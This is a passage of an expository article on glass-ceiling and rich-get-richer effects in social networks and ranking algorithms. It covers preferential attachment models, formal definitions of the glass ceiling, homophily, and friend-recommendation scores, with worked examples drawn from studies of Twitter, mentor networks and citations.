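# Glass-ceiling and rich-get-richer effects in algorithmic ranking

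## The two effects and how they are measured

Ranking algorithms set the order in which people see search results, posts, job candidates and one another. Many of them treat past attention as a sign of quality or relevance, so an account with many followers or a paper with many citations ranks higher and more people see it. Researchers have studied two possible consequences. In the rich-get-richer effect, which sociologists also call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect, individuals with more attention or links gain new ones faster because they already have more. In the glass-ceiling effect, a group's share shrinks toward the top of the ranking, and not merely because the group is small. Both effects existed before computers, so it is hard to say how much of either an algorithm causes.

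### A list of three names

On 30 July 2010, Twitter (now X) began showing users a "Who to Follow" box, usually with three names. Gupta, Goel and the other engineers who built the system reported in *WTF* that it was responsible for millions of new connections a day. Many of the names came from a friend-of-friend search, which found the accounts a user followed and then picked from the accounts those people followed. Someone with a million followers appears in far more of these searches than someone with twelve.

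Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the followers that accounts gained in the four weeks before the launch with those they gained in the four weeks after the rollout. Accounts with 100,000 followers or more gained new ones about 50 per cent faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them roughly 15 per cent faster. The gap between popular accounts and the rest grew, even though both groups benefited.

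That result is about individuals and leaves open what happened to groups. Suppose women are half of a platform's users but only a third of its very large accounts. A list that helps large accounts most will then help men more than women on average, even if nobody gave the system any information about gender. Su and colleagues sorted accounts by follower count, so their figures cannot show whether this happened on Twitter. Studying the effect on groups requires data on who belongs to which group and a different kind of measure.

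### From the Matthew effect to preferential attachment

The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. He was writing about science, where a famous researcher tends to get more credit than an unknown one for comparable work. Sociologists have since applied the idea more broadly. Zhao and Garip, in *Network diffusion under homophily and consolidation as a mechanism for social inequality*, describe cumulative advantage as a general mechanism by which people who start with an advantage receive larger gains.

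Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, put the rich-get-richer idea into mathematical form for citations in the 1970s. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert built it into a model of growing networks and called it preferential attachment, the name still used today. The model uses each person's degree, which is the number of links that person has. (In-degree counts only incoming links, such as followers or citations.) When a newcomer makes a link, the probability of choosing any given person is that person's degree divided by the sum of everyone's degrees. If the degrees add up to 48, the newcomer chooses a person with 8 links with probability 8/48, or one in six, and a person with 3 links with probability 3/48, or one in sixteen. Each new link raises the recipient's chance of getting the next one.

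This model produces large inequalities even though nobody in it is more talented than anybody else. Real networks may not follow the rule exactly. On Twitter, Su and colleagues found that an account's ordinary growth rose less than proportionally with its follower count, while the number of times the system recommended the account rose proportionally. Such an algorithm can therefore bring a network closer to preferential attachment than its users would on their own.

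### What counts as a glass ceiling

The phrase "glass ceiling" comes from the workplace. A *Wall Street Journal* article made it popular in 1986, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 set up the 21-member Federal Glass Ceiling Commission to study the problem in American companies. In 1995 the commission's chair described the ceiling as an "unseen, yet unbreachable barrier" that keeps women and minorities from the upper rungs, whatever their qualifications or achievements (quoted in Industrial Management, 2016). The commission (1995) cited surveys in which men held 95 to 97 per cent of senior management posts at large companies. *The Glass Ceiling*, a briefing for the US Congress (Levine, 2000), reports that women made up 47 per cent of all employed people in 1999, but 11.9 per cent of corporate officers at the 500 largest companies and 5.1 per cent of those in the very top posts there.

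A falling share is an outcome, and several different processes can produce it. In 2001 the sociologist David Cotter and colleagues therefore proposed four criteria for calling an inequality a glass ceiling, which Huet, Gargiulo and Pratto (2020), in *Can gender inequality be created without inter-group discrimination?*, later applied to a simulated society:

1. The job-relevant characteristics of the people concerned do not explain the difference.
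2. The difference is greater at higher levels of an outcome than at lower levels.
3. The inequality lies in the chances of advancing to higher levels, and not only in the proportions of each group already there.
4. The inequality grows over the course of a career.

Huet and colleagues applied such criteria to a simulation in which forty artificial agents meet in random pairs and revise their esteem for themselves and for others. Half of the agents give much more weight to speakers they hold in higher esteem than themselves, while the other half listen more evenly. Agents ignore each other's group. The even listeners almost never reached the top dozen ranks, which satisfies the second criterion. They were also less likely than the others to move up from a given rank, especially a high one, and Huet and colleagues took this as evidence for the third and fourth criteria. They could measure this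 because a simulation records every move of every agent. A researcher with a single snapshot of follower counts can test the second criterion and, given good data on merit, the first. Testing the third and fourth requires following people over time.

The second criterion excludes a gap that is the same at every level. If a company pays women ten per cent less than men in every grade, the gap may well be discrimination, but it is not a glass ceiling, because women in the top grade are no worse off relative to their male colleagues than women in the bottom grade.

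Measuring promotions takes more care because a constant disadvantage compounds with each step. In *The Glass Ceiling Hypothesis*, Baxter and Wright (2000) describe a hypothetical company that starts with 6,400 men and 4,096 women below management. Half of the men are promoted at every step. In one version, a quarter of the women are promoted at every step, so men always have a two-to-one advantage. In the other, the men's advantage shrinks from two to one at the first step to 1.16 to one at the last.

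| Level | Men | Women (constant 2:1) | Women's share | Women (shrinking advantage) | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line supervisors | 3,200 | 1,024 | 24% | 1,024 | 24% |
| Managers, level 1 | 1,600 | 256 | 14% | 297 | 16% |
| Managers, level 2 | 800 | 64 | 7% | 98 | 11% |
| Managers, level 3 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 36 | 8% |
| Managers, level 4 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 14 | 7% |
| Top managers | 100 | 1 | 1% | 6 | 6% |

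Women can be nearly absent from the top even if the obstacles they face don't get worse on the way up. Baxter and Wright use the term "glass ceiling" only when women's chances of promotion, relative to men's, decline from level to level. In surveys from the United States, Australia and Sweden between 1980 and 1995, they found that women were less likely than men to hold authority in all three countries. But they found no systematic glass ceiling in the United States and only weak signs of one in the other two. Their samples of top managers were small, so they could have missed a moderate ceiling. *Equal Representation Does Not Mean Equal Opportunity* cites Dutch universities as a setting that does fit the strict definition, because women there face the largest barrier at the last step, from associate to full professor.

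Most research on networks and ranking uses the looser definition, which requires only a shrinking share at higher levels. By that definition, the company with a constant two-to-one advantage for men has a glass ceiling, because the ratio of women to men halves at each level and would approach zero in a taller hierarchy. However, a shrinking share alone is not enough to determine which step to fix. If the disadvantage is equally strong at every step, effort at the bottom reaches more people, as Baxter and Wright point out.

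### The formal definitions

Avin, Mathieu and colleagues define the share-based idea mathematically in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, and prove that a simple model of network growth produces the effect without a ranking algorithm. They divide a network into a red minority and a blue majority and measure a person's success by their degree. All their definitions describe what happens as the network grows without limit.

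The measure of power inequality is the ratio of the red members' mean degree to the blue members' mean degree. The network has power inequality if the limit of this ratio is at or below some constant smaller than 1.

The tail glass ceiling concerns only the best-connected members. A network has one if, for some cut-off k that rises as the network grows, the number of blue members with degree at least k grows without limit while the ratio of red to blue members with degree at least k tends to zero. The condition on the number of blue members prevents a few highly connected members from determining the result. Without it, a cut-off that only the single best-connected member reaches would make the ratio zero whenever that member is blue.

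The moment glass ceiling does not use cut-offs. It is measured by the mean squared degree of the red group divided by that of the blue group, and g is the limit of this ratio as the network grows. When g is 0, the network has what Avin and colleagues call a strong glass ceiling. Squaring gives more weight to the best-connected people, so one person with 100 links contributes as much as a hundred people with 10 links each. Neither kind of glass ceiling implies the other, and a minority can have a lower average degree without facing either.

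Avin and colleagues illustrate the definitions with ten people. The six blue members have degrees 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the four red members have 7, 5, 3 and 3.

- Mean degree is 5 for blue and 4.5 for red, a ratio of 0.9.
- Four blue and two red members have degree 4 or more, a ratio of 1/2. In the whole population the ratio is 4/6, so the red share falls from 40 per cent to a third.
- The mean squared degree is 172/6, or about 28.7, for blue and 92/4, or 23, for red. The ratio is about 0.8.

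The red group is behind in all three comparisons, but the tail ratio is unstable. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 brings it back up to 2/3, the population figure, because one blue member drops out. At 7 it is 1/2 again, and at 8 it is zero. The formal definitions concern limits in a growing network, so a group of ten people can neither have nor lack a glass ceiling in that sense.

Avin and colleagues also examined links between students and mentors in computer science, covering 434,232 researchers over more than thirty years. Women made up about 21 per cent of the whole network but less than 15 per cent of those with two or more links, and their share kept falling at higher degrees until the numbers became too small to interpret. This pattern is consistent with a tail glass ceiling, in which the share of women approaches zero as degree rises, but also with a share that eventually levels off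 at some low figure. A large dataset gives steadier estimates, but any finite dataset can only suggest a glass ceiling in the formal sense, not establish it.

### Measures for real rankings

Studies of actual platforms therefore rely on measures that work for a finite list, and they need separate ones for individuals and for groups.

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of inequality between individuals. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. It is the average gap between two people drawn at random, with replacement, divided by twice the mean. In the ten-person network the average gap is 2 links and the mean degree is 4.8, so the Gini coefficient is 2/9.6, or about 0.21. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) compute it from the scores that an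 algorithm assigns. They treat values below 0.3 as low and values of 0.6 or more as extremely high. The coefficient ignores group membership, so it would still be 0.21 if the four red members held the four best-connected positions.

The simplest measure for groups is the top-k share, which compares the minority's share of the top k per cent of the ranking with its share of the population. If its share of the top k per cent is smaller, the minority is under-represented there, which Espín-Noboa and colleagues call inequity. They also average the difference over all values of k and call a ranking fair if the average is within 0.05 of zero, a margin they describe as arbitrary. They acknowledge that the average can mislead, because over-representation at some values of k can cancel under-representation at others. Finding a glass ceiling requires comparing several values of k, because a group can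 be under-represented without its share shrinking further towards the top. For example, a group with 20 per cent of the population might hold 12 per cent of the places in each of the top tenth, the top hundredth and the top thousandth.

Two further quantities, exposure and coverage, describe what the system shows rather than what people end up with. Exposure is how often users see a person or that person's content. Coverage is the share of people whom the system shows to at least one user. If a platform gives each of its 1,000 members three suggestions, and the same 50 people fill all 3,000 places, coverage is 5 per cent. Exposure and degree can differ because users may ignore the suggestions they see. Comparing the two helps to separate the algorithm's contribution from the users'.

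Homophily, the tendency to link to people of one's own group more often than chance would produce, also needs a baseline. (Heterophily is the opposite tendency.) Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that the share of links that stay within a group depends heavily on group sizes. In a population split 90 to 10, people who chose their contacts at random would make 82 per cent of their links within their own group. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, account for this by subtracting the group's share of the population from the share of its outgoing links that stay inside it. In their sample from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, the minority was 30 per cent of users and had a homophily of 0.42, so about 72 per cent of its links stayed within the group.

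Measuring homophily means allowing for links per head as well as group size, because a group with more links per head will receive more links by chance. In the mentor network, Avin and colleagues would have expected about 128,000 links between a man and a woman from group sizes alone, but observed 101,607. Allowing for men's higher average degree reduced the expected number to about 110,800. This accounted for roughly two thirds of the apparent homophily, and the remainder was still far too large to be chance.

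### The rival explanations

A ranking can have few women near the top, or a rising Gini coefficient, even if the algorithm didn't cause it. Any study that attributes either outcome to the algorithm has to rule out at least four other explanations.

Population composition is each group's share of the people who could be ranked, including its share within each age or joining cohort. In the debate over American companies, Levine reports the "pipeline" argument that men dominated senior posts because too few women and minorities yet had the experience to fill them. Baxter and Wright similarly point out that when women enter a workforce in growing numbers, they fill the lower levels first, so a survey taken at one moment will seem to show a ceiling even where none exists. The same caution applies to the mentor network, where the proportion of women rose over the years, so women had on average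 had less time to collect students. On a social platform, people who joined early have had longer to gather followers.

Homophily can lower a minority's position in a network before an algorithm recommends anything, because members of a large group who prefer their own group link mostly to one another. But in simulations by Fabbri and colleagues, a minority that was homophilic enough gained more than its share of exposure. Zhao and Garip, who simulated the spread of a useful practice through a population, found that homophily widened the gap between groups only when traits such as income and education were strongly correlated. When the correlation was weak, homophily could even narrow the gap. A study therefore has to measure homophily in its own network rather than assume its effect.

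Differences in merit or activity could also explain unequal attention, since people who post more, or post better things, would gain more of it under almost any ranking. Espín-Noboa and colleagues simulated networks in which some members create far more links than others, and found that this was one of several factors that together drive inequality in the ranking scores. Merit is harder to account for because its obvious indicators, such as citations, partly reflect earlier exposure. Adjusting for them may therefore remove some of the effect under study. But Baxter and Wright note that if women have to be better qualified than men to reach the same level, comparing equally qualified people makes the gap larger.

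Users themselves also prefer popular accounts. Su and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a recommendation for a well-known account, perhaps because they recognised the name. A list that gave every account the same exposure would therefore still bring well-known accounts more followers.

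## Growth models without an algorithm

In 2015, Avin and colleagues proved that a glass ceiling can arise without a ranking algorithm, using a model that combines a minority, homophily and preferential attachment. Other researchers have since changed the model's assumptions and found that the minority's position depends heavily on them. These models provide a baseline for studying ranking systems. If a minority's share would already shrink towards the top when people link on their own, an algorithm is responsible only for what it adds to that pattern or takes away from it.

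### The biased preferential attachment model

The model begins with a small network, for example one red and one blue member with a link between them, and then adds one person at a time. Each newcomer goes through three steps:

1. The newcomer is red with probability r, which is below one half, and otherwise blue.
2. The newcomer picks an existing member with probability proportional to that member's degree.
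3. If the two have the same colour, they link. If their colours differ, the newcomer keeps the pick with probability ρ, and otherwise drops it and returns to step 2.

In the long run, r is the red share of the population. Homophily strengthens as the parameter ρ falls from 1, where colour makes no difference, to 0, where nobody links to the other colour. Everyone makes exactly one link on arrival, nobody leaves, and all members are equally able.

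Avin and colleagues have in mind doctoral students choosing a mentor. The bias in step 3 applies equally to both colours, and every student ends up with a mentor, but the bias affects female professors more. Male and female professors miss out on the same fraction of students of the other sex, and female professors lose more students this way because there are more male students than female ones.

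The main theorem applies when r is strictly between 0 and 1/2 and ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. The red members then have a lower average degree than the blue, and the network has both a tail glass ceiling and a strong glass ceiling (the version based on mean squared degree). According to a second theorem, there is no glass ceiling if the groups are equal in size or if ρ is 0 or 1, and no strong glass ceiling if newcomers pick existing members uniformly at random.

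### How the proof works

The proof starts by tracking the red group's share of all link ends instead of individuals. An urn can represent these link ends, with one ball for each end in the colour of the person there. Someone with eight links has eight balls, so drawing a ball at random selects a person with probability proportional to their number of links. Each new link adds two balls, one for the newcomer and one for the person chosen.

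Let α be the red share of the balls. A red newcomer keeps any given pick with probability D(R) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − ρ), and a blue newcomer with probability D(B) = 1 − α(1 − ρ). The new link therefore joins two red members with probability rα/D(R), and two blue members with probability (1 − r)(1 − α)/D(B). The expected number of red balls it adds is one, plus the first of these probabilities, minus the second. The share stops drifting at the value α* where that number equals 2α*:

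2α* = 1 + rα*/D(R) − (1 − r)(1 − α*)/D(B)

Exactly one α* between 0 and 1 solves this equation, and it is smaller than r. The red share tends to move toward α* from either side, so the make-up of the starting network does not matter. Even if every founder were red, a steady majority of blue newcomers would eventually put blue members in the highest positions.

The share of red balls in a particular network could be far from its expected value. Avin and colleagues therefore bound how much any one arrival can change the later total of red balls. They then apply Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of small random steps is likely to move, and find that the actual share settles close to α* with probability approaching one.

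The last step returns to individuals. With the share settled, a red member who has k links receives the t-th new link with probability close to C(R) × k/t, and a blue member with k links receives it with probability close to C(B) × k/t, where

C(R) = ½ [ρ(1 − r)/D(B) + r/D(R)]

C(B) = ½ [(1 − r)/D(B) + ρr/D(R)]

(The paper prints the formula for C(B) with its two denominators swapped. The form here agrees with the paper's own recurrence for members with one link.) Counting how many members enter and leave each degree then yields a power law for each group, in which the number of members with degree k falls off as k to the power −β, where the exponent β is 1 + 1/C.

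C is the fraction of a group's link ends that its members gained by being chosen, rather than by making their one link on arrival. Every link has one chooser and one chosen, so C is one half for the population as a whole. Red members are chosen less often than they choose, so C(R) is below one half and the red exponent is above 3. C(B) is above one half, and the blue exponent is below 3. The mean squared degree stays bounded as the network grows only if the exponent is above 3. It therefore stays bounded for red members but increases without limit for blue members, which produces the strong glass ceiling. The tail glass ceiling requires only that the exponents differ, because the group with the higher exponent becomes ever rarer at higher degrees.

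### A worked case

With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, newcomers keep seven in ten of their picks from the other colour. This homophily is mild, as about 34 per cent of links join a red and a blue member, compared with 42 per cent if people ignored colour. The equation gives α* ≈ 0.277, so red members, who are 30 per cent of the population, hold 27.7 per cent of the link ends. Their average degree is 1.85, compared with 2.07 for blue members.

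At this α*, D(R) is 0.783 and D(B) is 0.917. It follows that C(R) ≈ 0.459 and C(B) ≈ 0.516, and the exponents are about 3.18 for red and 2.94 for blue. They differ by 0.24, so for each tenfold rise in degree the ratio of red to blue members falls by about 43 per cent. The decline is gentler among people with few links, as the paper's recurrences show when one works them through:

| Minimum degree | Red members per 100 blue | Red share |
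|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 6% |

A network of a million members would still be far from the limit of zero. About 174 blue and 31 red members would have at least 100 links, about two blue members would have at least 1,000, and probably nobody would have 10,000. When Avin and colleagues simulated a network of that size with these settings, the best-fitting exponents were 3.07 and 2.86, slightly lower than in theory but with a similar gap between them.

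A red member is about 11 per cent less likely to receive the next link than a blue member with the same number of links, whether that number is 5 or 500. Because this handicap is constant, the model would have no glass ceiling by Baxter and Wright's strict definition. The handicap still compounds until red members are nearly absent from the top, as women are in Baxter and Wright's example of a company with a constant advantage for men. The model does meet the criterion that inequality should grow over a career. If a red and a blue member join at the same time, the blue one has on average 30 per cent more links once the network has grown a hundredfold, and more than twice as many once it has grown a millionfold.

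### Removing one ingredient

Red and blue are interchangeable when the groups are equal in size, and colour does not affect who links to whom when ρ = 1. In both cases α* equals r, both exponents are 3, and the red share is the same at every degree.

Complete segregation is an exception, which is surprising because it is the most extreme form of homophily. At ρ = 0 the population splits into two networks, and each grows by ordinary preferential attachment among its own newcomers. Both exponents are again 3, and red members, who make up 30 per cent of the population, hold 30 per cent of the places at every level. They compete only with one another for newcomers, whereas in the intermediate cases they also compete with a larger group whose leading members are already better connected.

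If newcomers choose uniformly at random, having many links no longer helps a member attract more. Very high degrees become exponentially rare in both groups, both mean squares stay finite, and their ratio settles above zero. This result is narrower than the abstract's claim that all three ingredients are necessary for a glass ceiling. Red members still receive links at a lower rate than blue ones. In the worked case, the model's rules imply that the red-to-blue ratio would fall by about 6 per cent with each additional link, which is still a tail glass ceiling. But the best-connected person among a million would have only about 20 links. Preferential attachment extends the disadvantage to people with hundreds or thousands of links.

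### Students and mentors

Avin and colleagues compared the model with their network of computer science students and mentors. Women's average degree is 1.48 and men's is 1.87. Both degree distributions roughly follow a power law, with an exponent of 2.91 for women and 2.58 for men. Women have the higher exponent, as the model predicts, and a gap of that size would roughly halve the ratio of women to men for each tenfold rise in degree. However, the theorem puts the minority's exponent above 3 and the majority's below 3, whereas both measured exponents are below 3.

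Women's share also drops too steeply at the start for the model to explain, from 21 per cent of all members to under 15 per cent of those with two or more links. When 21 per cent of newcomers are red, the formulas put the red share of members with two or more links above 17 per cent, whatever the level of homophily, so something else must account for the rest of the drop. Having two links roughly separates students who have gone on to supervise someone from those who have not. Women leaving research, or having joined it more recently, could therefore produce such a drop without any preference for popular mentors.

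Avin, Keller and colleagues inferred the mentor-student links from publication records. According to their slides, *Homophily and the Emergence of a Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, they assigned a gender when a dictionary of first names gave it a probability above 90 per cent. They accepted someone as a possible mentor only if that person's first article appeared more than four years before the student's.

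Avin and colleagues call their model simplistic and present it as one possible mechanism among several. It leaves out family responsibilities, for instance, and does not suit settings where links between pairs of people matter less than they do in academia. They note that only some models of the "leaky pipeline", in which women leave or slow down their careers more often than men, produce a glass ceiling. The leaky pipeline and the glass ceiling could also reinforce each other, if women leave because they see no chance to advance. Their preferred remedy is to bring in more women at the entry stage, because equal numbers of women and men remove the glass ceiling in their model.

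### From heterophily to segregation

*Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) also covers heterophily. Newcomers in its model can each make several links, and a parameter h sets their preference, from only the other group at h = 0, through no preference at h = 0.5, to only their own group at h = 1. For homophilic groups, the rule is equivalent to the earlier one with ρ = (1 − h)/h, so the worked case above has h ≈ 0.59.

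In simulated networks of 5,000 people with a 20 per cent minority, ranked by degree, the minority is over-represented at the top under heterophily. At h = 0 every link joins a minority member to a majority member, so the minority holds half of all link ends, shared among fewer people. Between 0.5 and 1 the minority is under-represented, especially in the smallest top slices of the ranking. Its disadvantage in gaining links is greatest at an h of roughly 0.8 and disappears at 1. At 0.8, minority members attract few newcomers from the majority and also lose some newcomers from their own group to popular majority members. As h rises further, more of their own group's newcomers link to them, which makes up for these losses.

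On this curve, two different levels of homophily can give the minority the same exponent, so the degree distribution alone is not enough to infer how people chose their links. Summary measures of mixing can also be misleading. An earlier paper, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), gives the example of a 20 per cent minority with an h of 0.1 and a majority with an h of 0.7. The usual index of homophily would be close to zero, as if people ignored group membership when choosing links.

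That paper also compared the model with three real networks. Among 16,730 sex workers and their clients, where links run between the groups, clients were the minority but were over-represented among the best-connected. In a network of scientific collaborations with moderate homophily, women were at or below their population share. In a network of citations between two branches of statistical physics with extreme homophily, the smaller branch was heavily under-represented. The researchers estimated homophily from each network before simulating it, so the comparison tests whether homophily and group size can reproduce the observed rankings. It cannot rule out other causes that would produce the same pattern of links.

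### Followers and citations

These models treat links as undirected, although following someone or citing their work has a direction. *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2021) gives every link a direction and allows the two groups to differ in homophily. At each step, a newcomer gains a follower, a newcomer follows an existing member, or one existing member follows another. People with many followers are more likely to gain new ones, but this advantage shrinks as δ, a constant added to everyone's count, gets larger.

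Their definition of a glass ceiling also differs from that of Avin and colleagues. For each group, they divide the number of people who have at least k followers by the number who follow at least k others, to allow for popularity that comes only from following people who follow back. A minority faces a glass ceiling if its ratio, divided by the majority's, tends to zero as k rises. The network in Avin and colleagues' model is undirected, which makes the two counts identical, so the model could never have a glass ceiling by this definition.

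Nettasinghe and colleagues show that, within each group, the number of followers and the number of accounts followed have separate power laws. A ceiling exists exactly when the follower exponent minus the following exponent is larger for the minority than for the majority. The theorems hold only when δ is large enough that preferential attachment is not too strong. If neither group has a preference, the two groups have the same exponents whatever their sizes. If the minority follows only its own members and the majority follows only the minority, majority members have no followers in the long run, and the majority faces the ceiling.

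Much of science may be closer to that second case than one would expect. In *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026), Nettasinghe, Krishnamurthy and the same two co-authors fit the model to citations between authors in six fields. They divide the ratio of citations received to citations given for women by the same ratio for men, so a value of 1 means parity. Homophily above 0.5 means that a group favours its own members.

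| Field | Women among authors | Women's homophily | Men's homophily | Observed ratio | Ratio from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 34% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Economics | 28% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Management | 35% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 16% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer science | 26% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Psychology | 50% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

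Women are below parity everywhere, but a larger share of women does not always mean a smaller gap. Political science has a larger proportion of women than computer science but a much wider gap. The difference is that in political science, men favour men far more than women favour women.

Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy then divided the same authors by institution. Authors at the world's top 100 universities are a minority too, yet they receive more than their share of attention in all six fields. They cite one another heavily, with a homophily above 0.7, and other authors also favour citing them. When the researchers counted only the top 10 universities as elite, the elite's advantage grew, almost doubling in management, economics and computer science. Gender and institutional prestige were virtually uncorrelated, so one gap does not explain the other.

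In this model, a gap persists even when the groups are equal in size if one is more homophilic than the other, and adding women to a field where men strongly favour men might widen it. Avin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their model applies a single ρ to both groups, which makes groups of equal size identical in every respect. Whether to recruit more women or change whom people cite therefore depends on whether homophily is symmetric, and in four of the six fields it clearly is not.

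The citation results concern group averages, so they do not show whether women's share shrinks towards the very top. They also provide little evidence about the rich-get-richer effect. In political science, management and physics, the best fit has δ = 1,000, which makes an author with 100 citations only 10 per cent more likely to be considered for citation than an author with none. The fitted homophily summarises who cites whom, so it would also reflect men and women working on different topics, or any influence of the search tools that authors used to find papers.

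A preference for similar topics could leave women with fewer links even if nobody considered gender. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) derives this effect for people who differ in two traits. Suppose one trait is gender, and people care only about the other, which divides them into two groups. Whichever gender is over-represented in the larger group will then have more links per person.

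### A share that rises before it falls

In all the models so far, a disadvantaged minority's share falls steadily from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Chasm in Hegemony*, found that in chat groups the minority's share instead rises with group size and then falls. Their data from QQ, a Chinese messaging service, covered 58 million groups and 274 million users, of whom 42.5 per cent were women. They counted a group as female-dominated if its proportion of women was above that average, and the share of such groups peaked at about 55 members. In 1,663 Indian political groups on WhatsApp, groups opposed to the ruling party were the minority, and their share peaked at around 85 members. The researchers call the pattern a chasm, because someone looking only at small groups and someone looking only at large ones would draw opposite conclusions about which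 side the network favours.

The peaks are not confined to a few unusual groups. About 41 per cent of QQ groups have fewer than 55 members, and friendship links on Instagram showed the same rise and fall. But Zhang and colleagues covered only a limited range of group sizes. They stopped at 100 members on QQ because it caps group size, and on WhatsApp they left out groups with fewer than 52 members for privacy reasons and groups with more than 165 because there were too few.

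To explain the pattern they changed the way people join. In their model a person sometimes picks a group in proportion to its size and sometimes picks any group with equal chance. Homophily can apply to either kind of choice or to both:

| Where homophily applies | Tail glass ceiling | Chasm |
|---|---|---|
| Only when picking by size | Yes | Possible |
| Only when picking with equal chance | No | No |
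| Equally to both | Yes | No |
| No equal-chance picks at all | Yes | No |

A chasm together with a glass ceiling thus requires both equal-chance joining and homophily that operates only, or at least differently, when people are drawn to large groups. Equal-chance joining lets small groups grow. Minority members who turn down the big majority groups then build up medium-sized groups of their own, while the majority's preference for its own large groups still dominates the top. The data show the groups' final sizes but not why people joined, so they cannot establish whether people really behave this way. Comparing only two levels of a ranking can mislead an auditor, since a share that rises between them can still collapse higher up.

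### The homophily trap

Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, removed preferential attachment and asked what happens when only the minority becomes more homophilic. In their model, the probability that two people link depends only on their groups. A more homophilic minority gains links within the group and loses links to the majority. In a network of N people, n of them in the minority, a small rise in the minority's homophily changes its average degree at a rate of (n − 1) − (N − n)/2. The majority's average degree falls at a rate of n/2, because it loses the same links between the groups.

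The two rates are equal when the minority is (N + 2)/(4N) of a population of N people, a share that approaches 25 per cent as the network grows. Below that share, more homophily puts the minority further behind the majority, which Oliveira and colleagues call the homophily trap. In a network of 1,000 people, raising the minority's homophily by 0.1 widens the gap by about ten links per person if the minority is 20 per cent of the population, but improves its relative position by about ten links per person if it is 30 per cent.

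The threshold applies to the gap between the groups, not to the minority's own number of links. By the same equations, when the homophily of a 30 per cent minority rises by 0.1, the minority loses about five links per person, and the gap narrows only because the majority loses fifteen. The minority's own average starts to rise only when it exceeds about a third of the population. The 25 per cent threshold does not depend on how homophilic the majority is, but it does depend on how this model converts lost links outside the group into links within it. The model of Avin and colleagues has no such threshold, and a minority of any size eventually faces a glass ceiling. A minority of 40 per cent would avoid the trap but still see its share shrink among the most-linked people once popularity attracts links.

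### Inequality with no preference for one's own group

Every mechanism described so far needs homophily of some kind. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a model without it. The model has a privileged and an unprivileged group, either of which may be the larger, and people have no preference about which group their contacts belong to. People receive opportunities such as jobs or referrals from outside the network, and privileged people receive more. Each person can use only one opportunity and passes any spare ones to contacts. Both people must give something up to maintain a link, and it forms only if both expect to benefit.

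Suppose everyone receives either two opportunities or none. A privileged person receives two with probability 0.5 and an unprivileged person with probability 0.1, and each person loses 0.15 by forming a link. The first link between two privileged people is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each, the chance that one has nothing while the other has a spare, so they form it. Between two unprivileged people, the link is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to each, so they don't. An unprivileged person would want to link to a privileged one, but the privileged person would decline because the link would be worth at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to them.

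Without any recommendations from the platform, the privileged pair off among themselves, and the network looks strongly homophilic although no one prefers their own group. Their average benefit after costs rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while that of the unprivileged stays at 0.1, so the ratio between the groups rises from 5 to 6. Dwork and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever the cost of a link lies between two thresholds, here 0.09 and 0.25.

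The model assumes that groups differ in privilege, whereas Avin and colleagues assume that they differ in size. It compares averages, so it does not show that a group's share shrinks towards the top. It does imply that segregation in a professional network is weak evidence of prejudice among its members. Leaving users to choose their own links also does not guarantee that inequality between the groups stays the same. If privilege is unequal enough in the model, recommending links between the groups raises both the average benefit and the worst-off person's benefit, because fewer opportunities go to waste.

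## Ranking algorithms applied to a fixed network

The simplest way to find out what an algorithm adds to the patterns people produce on their own is to run it once on an existing network and compare who ranks highest before and after. The "before" ranking usually orders people by degree, and the "after" ranking orders them by the algorithm's score or by how often it would recommend them. Both rankings use the same people and links, so population composition, homophily and merit are the same in both, and any difference must come from how the algorithm's rule works on that particular network.

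### How the algorithms score people

The Adamic-Adar score is a common method for suggesting friends. To score a candidate for a user, the algorithm finds everyone linked to both of them and adds 1/log(d) for each, where d is the shared contact's number of links. With natural logarithms, a shared contact with 10 links adds 0.43 and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14. Popular contacts count for less because two people who both know a celebrity may have little else in common. The score doesn't discount the candidate's own popularity, however, and someone with 500 contacts has far more chances of sharing one with any given user than someone with five.

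A two-step random walk goes from the user to a random contact, then to a random contact of that person. Each shared contact adds 1/(user's degree × shared contact's degree) to the chance that the walk ends at a given candidate. The walk therefore reduces the weight of popular shared contacts more than Adamic-Adar does. A shared contact with 1,000 links adds a hundredth of what one with 10 links adds, compared with a third under Adamic-Adar. The walk still favours well-connected candidates, because each of their links is another route by which it can reach them.

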